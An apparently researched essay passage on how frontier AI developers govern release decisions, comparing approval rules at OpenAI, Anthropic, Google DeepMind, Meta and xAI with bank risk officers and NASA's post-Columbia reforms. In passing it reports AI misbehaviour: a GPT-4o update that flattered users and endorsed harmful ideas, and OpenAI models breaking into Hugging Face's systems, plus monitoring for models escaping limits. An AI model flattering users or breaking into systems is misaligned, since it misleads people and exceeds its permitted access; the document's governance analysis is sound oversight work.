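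Altman belonged to the committee when the board created it in May 2024, and left in September, when it became independent of management. Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor, became its chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, retired US Army general Paul Nakasone, and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. These three also sat on the company's seven-member board after the 2025 reorganisation. If the membership hasn't changed, they need only one more director to reverse a decision by Altman. If the committee needs a majority to block a release, a two-two split would let the release go ahead.

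The committee is not publicly known to have used its power. It may never have disagreed with management, or managers may postpone launches before it has to vote. Minutes showing launch dates before and after the committee's briefings would help distinguish these explanations. Without them, the SSC is evidence that OpenAI's directors have a veto, but it is unclear whether management expects them to use it.

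### Anthropic's two approvers

OpenAI's procedure requires one person's approval, while Anthropic's requires approval from both the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). Anthropic's experts draft a risk report, other staff look for weaknesses in it, and the CEO and RSO then review the report and the criticism. Approving a risk report does not approve a release, because the reports come out every three to six months rather than with each new model. The RSO therefore has a separate duty to approve relevant development and deployment decisions. The RSO is also responsible for checking major contracts against the Responsible Scaling Policy and for interpreting that policy.

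The policy doesn't specify who appoints the RSO or what happens if the RSO and the CEO disagree. The most natural reading is that a plan can't go ahead without both approvals, which would give the RSO a stronger formal position than any safety officer at OpenAI. But the policy describes the RSO only as "a designated member of staff", with no fixed term and no protection against dismissal. If Dario Amodei can designate someone else, he could respond to a refusal by choosing an RSO who would approve the plan.

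The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) usually receive the report, the decision and the staff's feedback only after approval. But when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks from competitors, an argument Anthropic calls "marginal risk", both bodies must also approve the plan, so either can hold it up.

Anthropic doesn't specify who judges whether the argument plays a major role. The RSO interprets the policy, so the check on the CEO and the RSO may begin only when one of them decides that it applies. Directors and trustees who read the report could object that the argument was more important than its authors admitted, but by then two founders may already have carried out the decision.

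The rule could well become important because, on thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will not slow its work on the most advanced models unless the whole industry does. A company that carries on because its rivals do will find it hard to avoid the marginal-risk argument. OpenAI's rule for a similar situation is looser and doesn't require the board's prior approval. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own, provided that overall risk does not rise meaningfully, that it announces the change and that it stays more protective than the rival.

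The trust gained more influence over risk reports in April 2026. It can now request an outside review of a report, and Anthropic needs its approval for the choice of reviewers. The trust can also declare on its own that the public version of a report leaves out too much. If it does so for a report on a model able to automate AI research, Anthropic must bring in at least one outside reviewer. These are probably the trust's most dependable powers over a risk report, because they need nobody else's consent. But reviewers can only comment, and the CEO and the RSO may have acted before the comments arrive. Anthropic may send reviewers the report up to a week after the board and the trust receive it, and asks for comments within 30 days.

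The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, counted these approvals among the most important commitments in the rewritten policy. He also thought the policy would do little to bind Anthropic, since the company can change it at any time, and that Anthropic is essentially asking outsiders to trust it. The approval rules could still be useful as a delay, because the CEO and the RSO would have to ask the board to approve an exception and then publish it.

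### When the safety officer is a founder

Every publicly known RSO has been a founder of Anthropic. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a forum post from October 2024, announced that Jared Kaplan would take over from Sam McCandlish as RSO. Mowshowitz listed the chief science officer, Kaplan's other title, among those with a veto under the February 2026 policy, so Kaplan is probably still the RSO. In October, International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* listed Kaplan and McCandlish among the seven founders who control the special voting share.

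A founder can refuse the CEO at less personal risk than an ordinary employee. Kaplan has his own vote in Founder LLC, a great deal of money and a scientific reputation that doesn't depend on his job. An ordinary employee in the post might worry about losing her salary, her shares and her colleagues' goodwill. A founder would be an excellent choice if the only danger were that the CEO might bully the RSO.

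The other danger is that both approvers will make the same mistake. Suppose that each would wrongly approve one dangerous model in five. If their mistakes are independent, they will both approve only 4% of dangerous models. If they always make the same mistakes, they will both approve 20%, and the second approval adds nothing. However, independent approvers also hold back more safe models. If each would wrongly reject one safe model in ten, two independent approvers would hold back 19% of safe models, compared with 10% for a pair who always agree.

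Amodei and Kaplan have worked together for years, so they are likely to agree more often than Amodei and an outsider would. Kaplan also defended Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to pause. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that he told Time unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The founder who was probably in charge of the rules therefore agreed with the company about relaxing the most demanding one. He may have been right, and his answer does not show that he would approve a particular dangerous model.

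An RSO appointed by the trustees for a fixed term would be more independent than Kaplan but might know less about the models, and would depend on researchers who may be unwilling to confide in an outsider.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind relies on internal councils for approval. Its Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in February 2025, sets "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. When tests show that a model is nearing one, staff prepare a response plan for approval by bodies such as DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, or Google's Trust and Compliance Council. A model that has reached such a level can go on general release only after the appropriate body accepts the case that it is safe.

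The framework doesn't specify which of the two councils reviewing safety makes the final decision, who appoints the councils, or what happens if they disagree. In 2025 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, led the AGI Safety Council, and Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council. Demis Hassabis could presumably settle a dispute within DeepMind, and Google's management could overrule him.

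Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025, describes a leadership team that can approve a release, ask for more tests or require stronger protections. Meta didn't name the team's members or explain who chooses them. It committed to withholding "high" risk models and stopping work on "critical" risk ones, but the leadership team classifies the models, and its members may include people whose products depend on them. The framework has no procedure that would let a safety employee overrule Zuckerberg.

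xAI's Risk Management Framework, from August 2025, is the least specific about people. The company stated that it intended to appoint "risk owners" for particular dangers, and it set some numerical limits, such as how often a model may answer forbidden questions. It didn't identify anyone who approves a release. A numerical limit can restrain a founder if staff refuse to launch a model that fails the test, but somebody still has to have the authority to refuse.

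In the table, a year in brackets marks a framework from 2025 that the company may since have revised.

| Company | Who advises | Who approves | Who can block or reverse | If they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The SAG, which leadership appoints | The CEO or a delegate | The SSC can delay; the board can reverse | The CEO's decision stands unless the SSC or board acts |
| Anthropic | Internal experts and other staff | The CEO and the RSO; also the board and LTBT if marginal risk plays a major role | Any required approver, by refusing | No tie-break specified |
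| Google DeepMind (2025) | Staff who test models and plan responses | One or more internal councils | The responsible council, by refusing | No tie-break specified |
| Meta (2025) | Research and product teams, with other reviewers | An unnamed leadership team | The leadership team, by refusing | No tie-break specified |
| xAI (2025) | Risk owners, once appointed | No decision-maker named | No one named | No tie-break specified |

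### The GPT-4 test in India

In late 2022, OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve major releases. But Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India before the board had reviewed it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test to The New York Times in 2024. Microsoft first denied it and then confirmed it.

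Nobody is known to have objected in advance, probably because few people knew about the test. Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), recounts that neither Altman nor Brockman mentioned it during a six-hour board meeting. OpenAI's independent directors found out just afterward, when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway. According to Hagey, Altman also told directors that winter that the safety board had approved three new features for GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the documents and found approval for only one.

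The safety board had a right of joint approval but no way to enforce it against Microsoft, a partner that already had the model and ran the test itself. The episode was therefore not simply a case of Altman overruling his safety staff. According to Kokotajlo, the safety board did nothing to stop a wider release once it knew about the test. The episode damaged the independent directors' trust in what Altman told them, and they dismissed him about a year later. If a launch can go ahead without the required approval, an engineer who controls access to the model may have more real authority than the safety board.

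### A week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, a day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, The Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet the date, and had invited staff to a launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. One employee told the paper that OpenAI had "basically failed at the process". A member of the preparedness team defended the tests as thorough but admitted the team didn't want to work that way again. OpenAI denied cutting corners.

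It is not publicly known who set the date or whether anyone on the SAG asked for more time. In the system card it published in August, OpenAI rated the model a borderline "medium" risk for persuasion and "low" for the other dangers the framework then covered. The framework allowed release at medium, so the hurried tests don't seem to have let through a model that it would have stopped. But because the launch was already arranged, the people who rated the model had an obvious reason not to find a problem.

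OpenAI later changed its tests, saying that it now released better models more often. The 2025 framework requires automated tests for every covered model and leaves slower studies to the SAG's discretion. This makes sense if the automated tests are reliable, because staff can run them repeatedly during training and need less time at the end. But it does not help the SAG get extra weeks for a study when the automated results are confusing.

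### The flattering update of April 2025

The clearest account of testers being overruled comes from OpenAI. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily, even about harmful ideas. Some expert testers had warned that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI went ahead and later called that the wrong decision. It began withdrawing the update three days after the launch.

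In its account, OpenAI says "we" made the decision and names no executive. That November, The New York Times reported that the doubters included the team responsible for the model's behavior, and that user engagement figures outweighed their doubts. The testers could only advise. They were also arguing from a feeling against numbers, which is a weak position when the person who decides has to justify a delay to colleagues in product.

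OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) would probably not have helped with the sycophantic update. Ten days earlier, OpenAI had removed persuasion, the category closest to sycophancy, from the dangers that its Preparedness Framework tracks. The framework is also limited to risks of mass deaths and enormous economic losses, so it doesn't cover a chatbot's personality.

Afterwards OpenAI committed to treating such behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the user metrics look good. This gave testers more influence, because the company could no longer dismiss a warning only for lack of numbers. But OpenAI didn't publish which testers could block a launch, or who could overrule them.

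### Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos

Anthropic's safety policy does not appear to have required the company to keep Claude Mythos from the public in spring 2026, though the decision is often cited as proof that the policy works. The policy's four capability thresholds cover known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, misaligned AI in important settings, and automated research, but not hacking, which was the reason for the restriction. Anthropic had revised the policy on 2 April, the same month as the Mythos announcement, to make clear that it could pause work on a model even when the policy did not require it.

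No public account names anyone who argued for a general release or against giving the model to the 50 or so organisations that received it. It is also unclear who decided to limit the release. The case is therefore good evidence that Anthropic's leaders were willing to hold back a model, but it offers little evidence that anyone else could have made them do so.

Commercial reasons may also have made the choice easier. A limited release needs less computing power than a general one, and giving large companies early access helps win them as customers. The test would have been harder if Anthropic had been short of revenue and a competitor had been about to release a similar model to everyone.

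Later in April, Anthropic gave the trust the power to request outside reviews, but did not say the change was connected to Mythos. By August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) included a section on how the company reviews a model before its own staff use it. A capable model can do harm inside the company that built it, and a review just before launch would come too late to affect decisions about internal use.

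### OpenAI slows down Astra

OpenAI faced that problem in the summer of 2026, when some of its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI later deactivated one of the models, which it had never released. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, which was not involved in the break-in, had reached the Critical threshold for hacking.

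The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified safeguards good enough for a Critical model. The company instead promised to slow development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It also told the White House that the release would be late.

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. Some work on Astra continued under stricter security, while much of the rest remained paused. Whether OpenAI kept to its own rule depends on whether those security requirements counted as the safeguards the framework called for.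 OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but on 18 August it still described an update as future work.

The company released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the new protections but doesn't identify who approved the release. The August post doesn't identify who ordered the pause, and it mentions neither a SAG recommendation nor an SSC review. Altman may have ordered the pause on the SAG's advice, or the security staff may have persuaded Brockman, who ran the computing infrastructure. No public account describes an objection from anyone who wanted to go faster.

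Toner called the pause a positive sign. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports her view that a developer should give itself "enough time" to meet a reasonable standard of safety, and does not need to commit to a delay of fixed length. This approach depends heavily on who decides how much time is enough. At OpenAI, the CEO or his delegate still decides, unless the directors step in.

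Staff at OpenAI gained some power to stop work before a release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a new alignment evaluation that a model has to pass before employees can use it widely. OpenAI also monitors its training runs for signs that a model is breaking out of its limits. After the most serious kind of alert, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, or if they disagree about the evidence, they are expected to pause the run, and they don't have to persuade Altman first.

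## Independence: whether safety staff report through research or apart from it

The OpenAI staff who can pause a training run work with people who want it to finish. Since July 2026, the company's safety teams have reported to an executive who is also responsible for research. A reporting line is the chain of managers who direct, assess and can dismiss an employee. Executives who want safety staff to report through research argue that this brings them into decisions earlier, while critics argue that it makes them easier to overrule. Banks and NASA have had the same argument for much longer than AI companies, and researchers and investigators have studied the results.

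### Four tests of independence

A safety team is independent if the people whose work it judges do not control it. To establish this, it helps to know who sets the team's goals, who assesses and pays its members, who can dismiss its head, and whether the team can take a concern directly to the board.

Whoever sets a safety team's goals can steer it away from an awkward subject before it has found anything. Pay and promotion decisions have a slower effect, as staff learn from them which findings their managers welcome. The power to dismiss the team's head matters most in an open dispute, and the rest of the team will remember how the dispute ended. Access to the board matters once managers have rejected the team's recommendations.

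A safety team can be independent of one person but not of another. A safety chief who reports directly to Sam Altman doesn't answer to the head of research, but she has no protection from Altman. That arrangement helps if researchers are hiding a problem from him, but does little if he knows about it and wants to launch anyway.

Independence is also different from expertise and from early involvement in a project. An evaluator may know more about hacking than anyone else in the company and have followed a model since training began, but still work for a manager who will miss a target if the model is late. An outside auditor may have nothing to fear from that manager but know little about how the model works. Early involvement can reduce independence, because people who helped design a model's training later have to judge their own choices.

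### Mark Chen's case for integration

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, explained the July 2026 reorganisation in a memo to staff that Wired's Maxwell Zeff obtained. Chen wrote that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them after much shorter cycles, so that "we have bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". In a separate statement, he said safety work should be part of developing the most advanced models, and safety staff should have an earlier and more direct say in decisions about models, products and launches.

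The technical case for placing safety staff within research is strong. Researchers choose the training data, the rewards and the tools a model can use long before anyone prepares a launch. If a reward teaches the model to cheat, a safety researcher who sits with the training team can get it changed that week. A reviewer who first sees the model two weeks before release can only ask for a delay or for protections around a model that still tends to cheat. Separate teams also need meetings, handovers and permission to see each other's work, which take up a larger share of the schedule as release cycles get shorter.

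Like OpenAI, Google and Meta spread their safety and responsibility staff across other teams and argued that the work should happen throughout the company rather than in a separate group, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024).

Chen's case depends on research managers giving safety findings proper weight even when that means delaying a launch or giving up a better model. One manager in charge of both research and safety can then settle a conflict quickly and with full knowledge of the facts. But if she gives the finding too little weight, nobody above her learns there was a conflict. Chen's own premise makes this more worrying, since shorter release cycles increase the pressure on managers as well as the need for coordination.

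### The case for separation

Critics of the July reorganisation argued that a safety team inside research has less leverage to delay or block a product than one that reports separately, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. Axios reported in 2024 that critics of the earlier changes at several companies thought a dedicated team was the best way to get safety work the resources it needed and a seat where executives make decisions.

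A separate safety team makes most sense if companies usually get into trouble over dangers that someone inside had already noticed. The team can keep raising such a danger after the researchers have decided it doesn't matter. It helps much less with dangers nobody has noticed, because finding them takes close knowledge of the model, which a separate team may have trouble getting. Researchers who expect a colleague to report on them may tell her as little as the rules allow, and after a few months she may be approving work she no longer understands.

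The dispute is therefore about how many problems each arrangement finds and how many of those reach someone who can act. Suppose an integrated team notices 80% of serious problems, but its managers pass on 60% of those to the CEO. The CEO then learns of 48% of all serious problems. A separate team that notices 50% but passes on 95% of those does almost as well, at 47.5%. Nobody has measured these percentages at an AI company, so people who disagree about reporting lines are mostly making different guesses about them.

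If the company kept both teams and each missed problems independently of the other, the CEO would learn of 73% of the problems. In practice the teams would often miss the same things, so the gain would be smaller. The calculation also leaves out the problems that an integrated team fixes early without telling the CEO, and fixing these may be the most valuable part of its work. Still, it suggests that a company can place some safety staff inside research and others outside it, if it is willing to pay for both.

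David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in October 2026, called for something like this, with the rigour of nuclear plants and more than one layer of protection against the same failure. But The News International reported that he blamed the company's culture more than any missing rule. If so, a second team with the same culture might not add much.

### OpenAI's reorganisations, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI has moved its safety staff often enough that its successive arrangements can be compared. In 2023 it set up the Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. It promised the team a fifth of the company's computing power. When both left in May 2024, the company dissolved the team and moved its work into other research groups. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Greg Brockman replied,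 in a post he signed for himself and Altman, that OpenAI was willing to delay releases over safety.

Superalignment had been part of research from the start, so its staff had no separate reporting line to lose when it ended. They did lose the team's own goals and a leader, Sutskever, who was both a co-founder and the chief scientist. He could argue with Altman almost as an equal, at least until Altman's failed dismissal in November 2023, and the researchers who stayed had nobody comparable to speak for them.

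OpenAI's Preparedness team, which tested models for catastrophic risks, changed leaders often. Aleksander Mądry, a professor at MIT, led it first, until OpenAI moved him to research on AI reasoning in July 2024. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* quotes a former senior employee as saying that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over from him, then stepped down in spring 2025 to become an intern on a healthcare team and write code again.

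That April a spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams now shared the preparedness work. OpenAI had put all the governance under the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), chaired by Sandhini Agarwal. Candela seems to have left by choice, and Mądry's new job was important. But a head who expects to stay less than a year has little time to build the standing needed for a serious dispute.

OpenAI later advertised for a new head of preparedness at $550,000 a year plus shares, and in February 2026 it hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic. Altman wrote that he would "sleep better tonight" and would work with Scandinaro "very closely", according to Mint's *'Things to move fast'*. In the same period OpenAI broke up its mission alignment team and transferred its seven employees, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The Next Web calls that team the successor to Superalignment,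 but its job was to promote the company's mission, which is very different from technical research on controlling AI.

In March 2026 Altman gave up direct oversight of safety and security. He told staff he wanted to focus on raising capital, supply chains and building data centres, according to The Information. Safety moved to the research organisation under Chen, and security moved to Brockman. Until then, safety staff had reported to a founder and could make their case to him directly. Now they had to persuade a research executive first, or go around him.

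The security staff still reported to a founder, Brockman, who also ran the computing infrastructure and was about to take over products. Security staff who wanted to shut off a model's access to the internet might therefore be asking him to slow his own projects.

The July reorganisation added another manager. When Johannes Heidecke left, his interim successor, Saachi Jain, began reporting to Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety. If Glaese reports to Chen and Chen to Altman, Jain is three steps below the CEO. Glaese had been head of alignment, and a research leader who understands the dangers may be a better advocate for safety than a safety chief whom researchers ignore. But she is now responsible for both research and safety, and those goals will sometimes conflict.

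Some observers took the departures as proof that OpenAI was cutting back on safety. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that Agarwal and Joshua Achiam, the former head of mission alignment, also left in July. Gizmodo compared leading safety at OpenAI to drumming for Spinal Tap, a fictional band that keeps losing its drummers. It also noted that there was no direct evidence that the company had reorganised to weaken safety checks and launch products faster.

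### Did OpenAI close its Preparedness team?

On 17 August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July and that senior staff in separate teams had taken over the work on biological and cyber risks. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) gave the same account. OpenAI denied the report the next day, but the Financial Times did not withdraw it. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) carried the same statement from the company.

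OpenAI said its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself all reported to Jain, which is close to the arrangement the newspaper described. The two sides differ over whether specialists in separate teams with a common manager still count as one team. OpenAI's statement did not mention Scandinaro, although Engadget had noted in July that the company still had a head of preparedness. A separate budget, a list of members and a head with no other duties would be good evidence for OpenAI's version.

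Constantin worried mainly that no single team now had a complete view of the risks. The best reason to share that worry is that risks can combine. A model that is good at hacking may be more dangerous if it can also improve itself, yet specialists in each subject could separately judge it acceptable. Jain could combine their findings, but she would do so as a manager inside research with many other responsibilities.

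OpenAI still acted cautiously under the new arrangement. On 7 August, about a week after the reported break-up, it announced the slowdown of its Astra model. This is some evidence for Chen's view, since staff inside research were well placed to see how quickly Astra's hacking ability was growing. But the evidence is weak, because OpenAI's models had just broken into another company's systems, and after that embarrassment even a badly placed safety team would have had the CEO's attention.

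In its August statement, OpenAI called Jain "our head of safety", without the word "interim". By October, the dismissal of three safety researchers had shown who could remove safety staff, at least below the most senior level. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, wrote that the head of safety had called him to a meeting and told him he was no longer trusted, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). The company's "research leaders" then defended the dismissals in a note, as Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reported. The three researchers addressed an open letter to the directors and the board's Safety and Security Committee only after they had lost their jobs.

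On the four tests, research executives now set the goals of OpenAI's safety teams, manage the people in them and can probably replace the teams' head. Access to the board is less clear. Employees can use the anonymous hotline that OpenAI announced in 2024, and the Safety and Security Committee can demand information from management. Neither gives Jain regular meetings with the directors without Altman, Chen and Glaese present.

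### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic also keeps most of its safety research inside its research organisation, including the alignment work that Jan Leike has led since he moved there from OpenAI. But Fortune reported in September 2025 that the company's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities such as hacking, belonged to the policy division under co-founder Jack Clark. The testers therefore didn't have to report bad news through the people who had trained the model.

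The team was independent of research in that arrangement, but not of the founders. As a founder, Clark could take a warning to Dario Amodei at little personal risk. But if the founders as a group wanted to release a model, the testers would have had no senior manager outside that group to turn to. The risk reports to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust partly make up for this.

At Google DeepMind, Anca Dragan's organisation combined long-term research on the safety of highly capable AI with safety training for the current Gemini models, according to a 2024 post by Rohin Shah and other members. This roughly fits Chen's sense of integration, because the same organisation studies future dangers and changes the product. The councils that approve releases add some separation, especially Google's Trust and Compliance Council, which is outside DeepMind. A safety researcher who loses an argument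 with a Gemini manager may get a second hearing there if someone puts the matter on the agenda.

All three companies have promised to give their directors more information. Under the voluntary accord they signed at the White House in September 2026, an independent board committee should receive reports from the teams that run safety controls, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. A different internal team should check that the controls work. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies have since set January dates for board reviews. A team that reports to the board through its managers is still less independent than one that can ask the board for a private meeting.

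### Risk officers at US banks

Banks have a similar conflict between traders, who earn money by taking risks, and risk managers, who can tell them to stop. In 2007, a year before it collapsed, the investment bank Lehman Brothers moved its chief risk officer, Madelyn Antoncic, to a government relations post and gave her job to its finance chief.

In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli examined 72 large US bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, from 1995 to 2010. They built an index of how strong and independent each company's risk management was. A company scored higher if it had a chief risk officer, if she was a senior executive and among the five best paid, and if her pay was closer to the CEO's. The index also took account of how often the board's risk committee met and whether its independent directors had banking experience.

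The main measure of danger was tail risk, the average loss on a company's shares over the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Companies with a higher score before the financial crisis had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and better returns during it. Over the whole period, a higher score in one year went with lower tail risk and a higher return on assets in the next.

This index measures status at least as much as independence. A well-paid risk officer may have great influence over a CEO who can still dismiss her at will. *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid, 2012) examines the reporting line itself, comparing the share returns and return on equity of US banks in 2007 and 2008. Banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board lost significantly less than banks where the officer reported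 to the CEO or someone else.

By contrast, most ordinary measures of good governance in that study, such as the proportion of independent directors, had no clear relationship with performance in the crisis, and some were associated with worse results. One possible reason is that directors who served shareholders well before 2007 encouraged the risks that shareholders then wanted. An independent board may therefore help little unless someone who understands the dangers can speak to it.

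Neither study shows that changing a reporting line makes a bank safer. A cautious board may both give its risk officer more power and refuse to buy risky mortgages, and its bank would then have done better even if the officer had reported to the CEO. Ellul and Yerramilli reduced this problem by following the same companies over time, which removes the effect of fixed differences between them, but a new CEO who strengthens risk management and sells the worst assets in the same year could still distort the results.

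The bias can also go the other way. Banks that know they are taking large risks have more reason to hire a powerful risk officer, which would make strong risk management look less effective than it is. The study by Aebi and his colleagues also covers only one crisis, so an arrangement that suited banks in 2008 might not have helped in a different one.

A better test would need a rule that forced some banks to change and left similar ones alone. US regulation came close in 2014, when the Federal Reserve required bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets to have a chief risk officer who reports both to the CEO and to the board's risk committee. Companies just above and below that size would make a fair comparison, though the Federal Reserve imposed other rules at the same threshold. The double reporting line is also relevant to AI companies because it lets the officer take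 part in daily decisions and still appeal to the board.

### What investigators found at NASA

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003 as it returned to Earth, killing its seven crew members. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and hit the left wing about 82 seconds after launch. Engineers saw the impact on film and asked for images of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not pursue the requests. Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights without destroying one, and the managers had come to regard foam strikes as a maintenance problem.

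The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported that August, gave NASA's organisation as much weight as the foam in explaining the accident. It found that safety staff had attended the important meetings but were passive. They depended on the shuttle programme for their money and could not carry out detailed analyses of their own. In a dispute, they had to accept the programme's engineering analysis or argue against people who nearly always knew more than they did.

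NASA had received similar advice after the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986, when a presidential commission called for an independent safety office. NASA created one at its headquarters, but the 2003 investigators found that the office had no direct authority over the programme's safety staff, whose funding still came from the programmes and field centres.

Schedule pressure made this dependence worse. NASA wanted to complete the core of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and managers gave staff a screensaver that counted down to the date. The investigators concluded that such pressure could influence safety discussions without anyone intending it.

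The investigators recommended an independent technical authority that would write the shuttle's technical requirements and have sole power to grant exceptions to them. It would also decide which events counted as abnormal and verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The investigators wanted to give engineers with deep technical knowledge the independence that the safety office had lacked. They separately recommended giving the headquarters safety office direct authority over the programme's safety staff, with its own resources.

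NASA opened an engineering and safety centre in 2003 to carry out its own tests and analyses. It then set up the technical authority under its chief engineer, who made specialists responsible for particular subjects. After Michael Griffin became administrator in 2005, NASA ran the authority through the directors of its field centres instead. The specialists stayed outside the programme managers' chain of command, but they were closer to the daily work than a headquarters office would have been.

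In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, opposed the next launch of the shuttle Discovery because foam might again come off the tank. Griffin overruled them. They did not appeal, since the crew could take shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery launched on 4 July and returned safely. That doesn't prove Griffin was right, because even a launch with a one-in-fifty risk of disaster would probably end safely.

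The two officers were independent enough to say no in front of their colleagues, but they could not stop the launch. Griffin had to take responsibility for a decision that everyone knew they opposed. An AI company that gave its head of safety the same position would make it harder for a founder to claim later that nobody had warned him.

### How far the comparison goes

AI companies resemble NASA most in that their safety staff depend on the people who run the project, who control the money, the schedule and much of the technical information. Both also have to interpret near misses. When a model breaks a rule in a test and harms nobody, researchers can get used to it, as NASA did with foam strikes on the shuttle. Researchers who have seen the behaviour 50 times may be the least likely to worry about it.

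The recommended authority would be harder for AI developers to copy. NASA had written requirements for the shuttle, including one that nothing should shed debris onto it, so an independent engineer could refuse an exception. AI developers have thresholds for some dangers but no agreed specification of a safe model. Before writing the rules, an authority would have to do research that only people close to the models can do, which supports Chen's side of the argument.

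The pace of AI development also supports his side. The shuttle flew for 30 years, so an engineer who moved to an independent office could use what she knew for much of her career. An OpenAI researcher who made the same move might know much less about the company's newest model within six months. A company could deal with this by rotating staff between research and an independent team, as long as the researchers they have criticised don't decide their next job.

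Other differences strengthen the case for separation. The astronauts knew they were taking a risk, while most of the people a dangerous model could hurt have no say in its release. NASA's investigators came from outside the shuttle programme and published their findings, but an AI company largely decides what outsiders learn about its failures. The president could replace Griffin, a government appointee, but a founder may be harder to remove because he holds special shares or because staff threaten to leave with him, as OpenAI's staff did when they threatened to follow Sam Altman to Microsoft.

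## Influence without formal power: expertise, tools and computing resources

A reporting line determines who can overrule or dismiss a safety officer, but not how much the founder-leader needs her. Some employees with no authority to block decisions still get their way because the company can't do without them.

### Power as the other side's dependence

In *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), the sociologist Richard Emerson argued that power is a property of a relationship rather than of a person. A manager may dominate one colleague and defer to another, so calling him powerful means little without saying over whom. Emerson defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, and he held that it equals B's dependence on A. That dependence grows the more B wants what A can provide, and shrinks the more easily B can get it elsewhere.

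Dependence is usually mutual. A founder needs evaluators to test a model before release, and the evaluators depend on the founder for their salaries, access to the model and time on the company's chips. If the evaluators are more dependent, the founder has what Emerson called a power advantage.

Rare expertise alone is therefore not enough to give an employee influence over a founder. The only person at a company who can detect a certain kind of deception in a model has no power over a founder who doesn't want to know about it, and even one who does will depend on her very little if a contractor can tell him.

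Emerson listed four changes that would make such a relationship more equal. A safety team that is short of chips could reduce its need for them, for instance by studying smaller models. It could find another source of chips, such as a university or a rival employer. It could make the founder value what it provides more, perhaps by helping him earn a reputation for caution that he then wants to keep. Or it could form a coalition that leaves him fewer alternatives. If every qualified evaluator refuses to approve a model after a one-week test, he can't turn to a more lenient one.

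The weaker side can also adjust its own values so that giving in hurts less, which Emerson called cost reduction. An evaluator who keeps getting a week for a month's work may come to believe that a week is enough. She will feel better, but the founder will have as much power over her as before. An outsider would see this as agreement, so a safety team's lack of complaints is weak evidence that it has what it needs.

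Emerson did not specify how to measure dependence in general, so it is easy to use his theory in a circular way, by inferring from the outcome of a dispute that the loser was more dependent and then using that dependence to explain the outcome. The theory is more useful when someone can assess dependence beforehand. For example, anyone who had known in November 2023 that Microsoft would hire OpenAI's staff could have predicted that the directors would lose, because the directors needed the staff much more than the staff needed them.

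### Why some departments have more say than others

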